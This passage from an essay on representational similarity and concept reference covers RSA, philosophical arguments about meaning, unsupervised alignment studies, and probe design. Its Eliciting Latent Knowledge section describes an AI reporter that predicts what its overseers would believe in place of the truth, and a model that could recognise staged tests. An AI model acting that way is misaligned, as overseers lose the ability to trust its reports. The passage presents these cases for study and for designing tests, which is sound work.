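With every label wrong, the squared rank differences sum to 12 instead of 6, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the right labels.

It remains because the exchange keeps the two animals together and the two vehicles together. Eight of the 24 possible pairings do this, with correlations from 0.43 up to the 0.89 already seen for exchanging dog with truck and wolf with car. Exchanging animals with vehicles changes nothing for the wheels detector, because the distances among 0, 0, 1 and 1 are the same as those among 1, 1, 0 and 0.

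RSA and CKA take the pairing of items as given. The researcher can match the row for "dog" in one table with the row for "dog" in the other because people and the model received the same photograph. The photograph is a real link to the world, but that link comes from the design of the experiment, not from the geometry. The link is also loose, because the photograph shows a dog, fur, grass and a certain pattern of light, and the pairing is correct whichever of these the model's vector depends on.

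### The dispute over state-space semantics

Philosophers argued about this before RSA existed. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the paper with the added-pixel experiments, traces the dispute in a supplement. Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that the brain represents things as patterns of activity across its neurons. Each thing has a position in a space with one dimension per neuron, so comparing two people's concepts of a dog means comparing two positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions are comparable only if the spaces are identical, and that no two people have the same neurons, connections and experiences.

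Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell got around this problem by comparing where items lay relative to one another within each neural network. They trained networks with different input codes and different numbers of units on the same data, and found that the arrangements were similar. Churchland considered this a decisive answer. He argued that people need only similar contents, and that relative positions measure how similar they are. RSA is a later development of the same method.

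Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had found a way to compare spaces of different sizes but had not answered their question, which was what makes two representations mean the same. Suppose one person's space has a dimension for loyalty and another's does not. How similar their concepts of *dog* are depends on how much loyalty counts towards being a dog, which can't be determined from the geometry. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, finds a related problem in comparisons of networks with brains. Correlation distance and Euclidean distance pick out different mechanisms, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which one matters for recognising objects.

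Fodor and Lepore also argued that identical geometries can have different meanings. One person might place dogs at "small, medium" on dimensions of size and speed, while another places them at "small, medium" on usefulness and furriness. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of them differently. A defender of Churchland can answer the loyalty argument by trying several weightings and reporting how much the score changes, but this doesn't help with the dog example, because the two spaces already match perfectly.

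Fodor also argued that any appeal to similar meanings is circular. Two people's concepts of George Washington might count as similar because the two share many beliefs about him. But if those beliefs are the same, the account still relies on identical meanings, and if they are only similar, the definition of similarity depends on itself. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, avoid the circle by comparing each person's concepts only with that person's other concepts, then looking for the pairing under which the two sets of relations agree best. Joan's *mushroom* corresponds to John's if it has the equivalent place in her system, even if only Joan knows that mushrooms grow from spores. This answers the charge of circularity, but Goldstone and Rogosky add that finding corresponding concepts does not connect either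 one to anything in the world.

### Newman's and Putnam's arguments

Two older arguments show why relations among representations can't make that connection by themselves. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that physics tells us only about the structure of the world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided there are enough of them. For example, someone could define a relation among a spoon, a river, the number nine and last Tuesday that assigns 2 to the spoon and the river, 3 to the number and last Tuesday, and so on through model A's six distances. So if we say that four things in the world are related in the same way as model A's points, we are saying only that four things exist.

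The obvious response to Newman's argument is to allow only genuine relations, such as visible resemblance. That seems right, but then arbitrary relations are excluded by a restriction that is not part of the structure. RSA scores are still informative despite Newman's argument, because the distances are measured rather than invented. The argument applies to the next step, which is inferring what a pattern represents from the fact that it matches.

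Hilary Putnam's argument, from his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, concerns language. Suppose someone pairs each dog with a car and reinterprets every word so that "dog" refers to cars, "car" refers to dogs, and "barks" applies to anything whose partner barks. "Dogs bark" is still true, because it now means that each car has a partner that barks. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. Exchanging labels in the four-item data lowered the correlation because the distances stayed fixed, whereas Putnam's exchange preserves truth because the relations change along with the names.

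Most people would say that "dog" refers to dogs because dogs, not cars, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the causal connection itself has to hold, whatever anyone's theory says about it. Lewis seems to have the stronger argument, but he also concedes that something outside the system of sentences fixes what the sentences are about.

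Putnam's earlier Twin Earth example, which Goldstone and Rogosky also discuss, illustrates this. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts in the same arrangement, so any similarity score between them would be perfect. Putnam argues that they still mean different things by "water", because different liquids surround them.

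### Can a language model inherit reference from text?

If causal connections fix reference, a model trained only on text seems to lack the connections it needs to refer to things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a symbolic AI program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every string of symbols leads only to more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models face the same problem, although they compute with vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Relational grounding, through links among representations, is the closest to what similarity scores measure, but they argue that the problem is about referential grounding, the connection between a representation and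 the thing it is about.

They think some language models have this connection. People write that dogs bark because dogs do bark, so patterns in text carry information about dogs. Training then shapes a model's internal states to use that information. On theories that trace a representation's content to its causal history, this can be enough for the states to be about dogs. They think the case is stronger for models trained further on people's ratings of their answers, since people tend to reward answers for being correct and not merely for sounding likely. They also argue that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection. A model trained on photographs with captions might link the two without either being about the world.

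*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this achievement is worth, given that Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether such models understand anything. Alignment raises a similar question. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Reference of this kind is easy to achieve and guarantees little. A model might refer to consent whenever it uses the word, because of the people who wrote its training text, and still decide what to do by checking for a signature. A developer who ties an objective to the model's representation of consent needs that representation to track consent, changing when consent changes and staying the same when only the signature does.

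### Does rich structure leave only one good mapping?

Someone who trusts similarity scores can reply that four items are too few. In a whole vocabulary, *dog* is related to leashes, wolves, cats, fleas and postmen, and nothing else may be related to all of them in the same way. If only one pairing fits well, the structure is enough to determine which of the model's representations corresponds to which human concept, and the swaps that worked on four items will fail. Researchers can test this by removing the labels and trying to recover the pairing from the two distance tables alone.

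Goldstone and Rogosky did so with artificial data. They scattered points at random on a plane, copied them with slight random shifts, and ran a small network in which each possible match between an original and a copied point gained support from other matches consistent with it. Larger sets were easier to match. With shifts of 0.3% of the plane's width, the network recovered every match in fewer than half of the runs with three points, 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. But the method was fragile, and doubling the shifts to 0.6% cut the success rate for fifteen points to 17%. That is still far above the chance of guessing all fifteen matches, which is less than one in a trillion, but human similarity ratings contain far more noise than these shifts did.

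Roads and Love (2019) used real concepts in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*. They built one set of vectors from words that occur together in text, and another from labelled objects that occur together in photographs. They scored thousands of possible pairings between the two sets by the rank correlation between their similarity tables, and checked whether pairings with more correct matches scored higher. With 10 concepts, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

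So structure becomes more informative as the set grows. However, Roads and Love sampled pairings at known levels of accuracy and did not search for the best one. They also warn of misleading mappings, which are wrong pairings that score higher than the right one, like the swap of dog and truck that scored 0.89. Mistakes between similar things are especially hard to detect. Swapping two items from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, while swapping items from different groups lowered it by 1.31%. The study used no human similarity judgments, though people had supplied many of the photograph labels.

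### Matching human and model colours

The method that researchers now use most for this task, Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, looks for the pairing that disturbs the distances least. With D and D′ for the two dissimilarity matrices, it minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all items i and j in one system and k and l in the other. The entry Γ_ik says how strongly item i is paired with item k. If each item has exactly one partner, the formula adds up the squared differences between matching distances.

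In the four-item example, the researcher first divides each table by its largest entry, so that both run from 0 to 1. The squared differences, summed over the six pairs, come to 0.094 for the right pairing, 0.112 for the next best and 0.119 for the pairing that swaps dog and truck. This method finds the right pairing, though by a small margin, whereas the rank correlation was higher for a wrong one. The computer search runs without the labels, which the researcher uses only afterwards to count correct matches.

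Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied the method to human data. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated the differences between pairs of colours from a set of 93. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, identifying each colour by its six-character web colour code. For comparison, they computed distances in RGB, which describes how a screen mixes a colour, and in LAB, which is designed to reflect human perception. The table compares each source with the people who had typical colour vision. Guessing would match about 1% of colours.

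| Source | Rank correlation with people | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB scores close behind GPT-4 on ordinary RSA, but only GPT-4's ratings match the human ones closely enough to identify individual colours. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that a model's relations can single out human concepts without help, and the only such evidence based on human similarity judgments. It comes from GPT-4's answers because Kawakita and colleagues had no access to its activations. They also note that the participants and most of the training text probably came from English-speaking cultures.

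The low scores are harder to interpret. Colours form a rough circle, and turning or flipping a circle changes few of its distances, so a modest distortion may be enough to lead the search to a wrong solution. A low score also doesn't rule out shared reference. Without labels, only 7.5% of the colour-blind participants' colours matched those of people with typical vision, far fewer than for GPT-4. Yet the two groups use colour words to refer to the same things, even though they perceive colours differently. A colour-blind person who asks for the red folder is asking for the same folder as anyone else.

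### Matching models with one another

Two other studies tested matching on much larger or more varied material, but compared models only with models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with encoders, networks that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They gave two encoders a million passages each, with no passage in common, and trained a translator called vec2vec to convert one encoder's vectors into the other's. Training pushed vec2vec towards three goals:

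- A translated vector should look like a real one to a second network trained to tell them apart.
- A vector translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Similarities among passages should survive translation.

A translated vector counted as a match if the closest of 8,192 real vectors came from the same passage. Across 20 combinations of five text encoders, 82% to 100% of translated vectors matched. Six of those combinations were easy because the encoders shared a design and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors matched about 0% of the time, so the matches there came from the translation.

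The method also failed badly in some tests. Accuracy between text encoders and the image-and-text model CLIP ranged from about 0% to 72%. On medical records, vec2vec achieved 1% for two encoder pairs that had reached 82% and 84% on ordinary text. Accuracy also fell to 1% when one encoder's share of the training data was cut to 10,000 vectors. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Someone using the method to match a model's representations with people's would have to recognise a good run without knowing the correct matches.

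*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) matched photographs with words. For each class of object, the researchers averaged a vision model's vectors for the photographs and, separately, a language model's vectors for phrases naming the class. They then searched for the pairing with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Ten classes allow 3.6 million pairings, few enough to check every one. The best combination of models matched all ten classes correctly, and most combinations exceeded the 10% accuracy expected by chance.

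For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to select classes that the two models already arranged alike, so these results show what is possible in favourable conditions. Even then, accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, and at 100 classes they could no longer confirm that the search had found the best solution. They mention two problems that a faster computer would not solve: some concepts, such as freedom of speech, hardly appear in pictures, and symmetrical arrangements have several solutions that fit equally well. The tests also had the advantage that people had already sorted the photographs into classes. When an algorithm grouped photographs of ten kinds of object instead, at most 51% of them received the right name.

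A few known matches can make the rest much easier to find. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words to two new images. It compared each word's relations to known words with each image's relations to known images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Goldstone and Rogosky saw the same effect in artificial data, where supplying one correct match improved many of the others.

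Rich structure therefore narrows down the pairing, most reliably for large sets of unlike things and least reliably for close neighbours. This weakens the relabelling objection but doesn't remove it, because the distinctions that matter for safety, such as that between consent and mere compliance, are often between close neighbours. Even a unique pairing would link the model only to people, not to the world. A person on Twin Earth would match a person on Earth perfectly, though some of their words would refer to different things. Ramidi and Scharp reject the idea that shared geometry reveals a deeper level of reality. The similarity could come from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth that affect all the data.

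### The diamond and the camera

Twin Earth requires two different liquids that nobody can tell apart, but a more realistic version of the problem occurs whenever two concepts agree on all the data a researcher has. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, centers on such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. They want to train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A thief could take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI system might represent the theft correctly while the people watching see nothing wrong.

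Suppose a researcher trains a concept probe for *the diamond is there* on 1,000 normal cases. In 700, the diamond is in its place and the camera shows it. In the other 300, a thief has taken it and the camera shows an empty stand. The labels for "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows it" are the same in all 1,000 cases, so a probe that reads either concept is 100% accurate. The two sets of labels also produce identical dissimilarity matrices, so RSA and CKA give the same score for both. Collecting more normal cases would not help distinguish the two concepts.

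Now add 50 cases in which the diamond is gone and a picture covers the lens:

| Cases | Number | Diamond is there | Camera shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, diamond in place | 700 | yes | yes |
| Normal, diamond stolen | 300 | no | no |
| Camera tampered with, diamond stolen | 50 | no | yes |

A probe that reads the diamond gets all 50 new cases right, and a probe that reads the camera gets all 50 wrong. The camera probe's overall accuracy is still 95% (1,000 out of 1,050), which looks excellent, so the researcher has to report the 50 cases separately. Jayabahu's truth probe failed in the same way once the answer the model was supposed to give differed from the true value.

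People relate the diamond to theft and insurance, and the camera to lenses and power cuts, and a model may well represent the two differently. A comparison can use this richer structure to distinguish the concepts only if its stimuli bring out the difference. A sentence such as "the diamond is gone, but the camera still shows it" could do so, but it is itself a case where one concept applies and the other doesn't.

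### Building a test that separates two concepts

The first task is to list the rival concepts. Every list should include whatever the labelers rely on, which here is the picture on the screen. In most hospital records, "the patient consented" and "the patient signed the form" agree. A relative's wishes, or the absence of a complaint, may agree with consent nearly as often.

The researcher then needs cases where each rival disagrees with the target, preferably in both directions. The 50 tampered cases don't rule out a probe for *the diamond is there and the camera shows it*, because both that and the target are false in all of them. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs cases where the diamond is in place but the lens is covered. For consent, the corresponding pair would be a sedated patient who signs without understanding and a patient who agrees aloud but signs nothing. The rivals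 are nuisance features like those in the tests of concept probes, but here they always match the concept in ordinary data, so someone has to create the exceptions.

The labels for the new cases must come from a source other than the camera. If people label the 50 tampered cases by watching the camera feed, they will write "the diamond is there" every time. The camera probe then scores 100% and the diamond probe 95%, so the wrong probe gets the higher score. A researcher who stages the theft can label the cases correctly because they know where the diamond is without looking at the screen.

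These cases must also stay out of the probe's training data, or the probe may learn to recognise the pictures used in the staged thefts. For the same reason, it is better to test several kinds of tampering than one. If a probe gets all 50 held-out cases right, its error rate on similar cases is probably below about 6%, but that figure doesn't cover kinds of tampering missing from the test. A causal test can check whether the system's actions depend on the diamond or on what the camera shows.

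### When people cannot label the cases

Staging works because the researcher knows the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mainly concerns cases where nobody knows it, such as a theft so sophisticated that no inspection would reveal it. People cannot label such cases and may not be able to think of them, yet a correct report from the system would be most valuable there.

If investigators check the vault with scales and a second camera, their labels improve, but a reporter trained on those labels could still learn to predict whether the investigators would conclude that the diamond is there, rather than report whether it is there. Such a reporter will pass every test the investigators can label. The Alignment Research Center considers ways to discourage it during training, including a preference for reporters that need less computation, but describes a possible situation in which each would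 fail.

Researchers can get partial evidence of shared reference by giving two teams different knowledge. One team stages thefts and records the truth, while the other labels cases from the camera alone, without knowing about the tampering. The researchers train the probe only on the second team's labels from normal cases, then test it on the staged thefts. If the probe agrees with the first team, it has picked up information its labellers could not see. That is encouraging, but whether the probe would also work on thefts that would fool everyone remains untested. A capable model might also recognise a staged theft as staged and represent it differently from a real one.

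For a concept like consent, it is harder to construct a case where the evidence and the truth differ, because no direct observation settles whether someone consented. A later interview could reveal that a patient had misunderstood the operation, which would show that their signature was misleading. But people who hear the same interview may disagree about whether the patient consented, and more information would not resolve that disagreement. Before testing whether a model tracks consent in such a case, the researcher would have to decide whose concept of consent the model should match.
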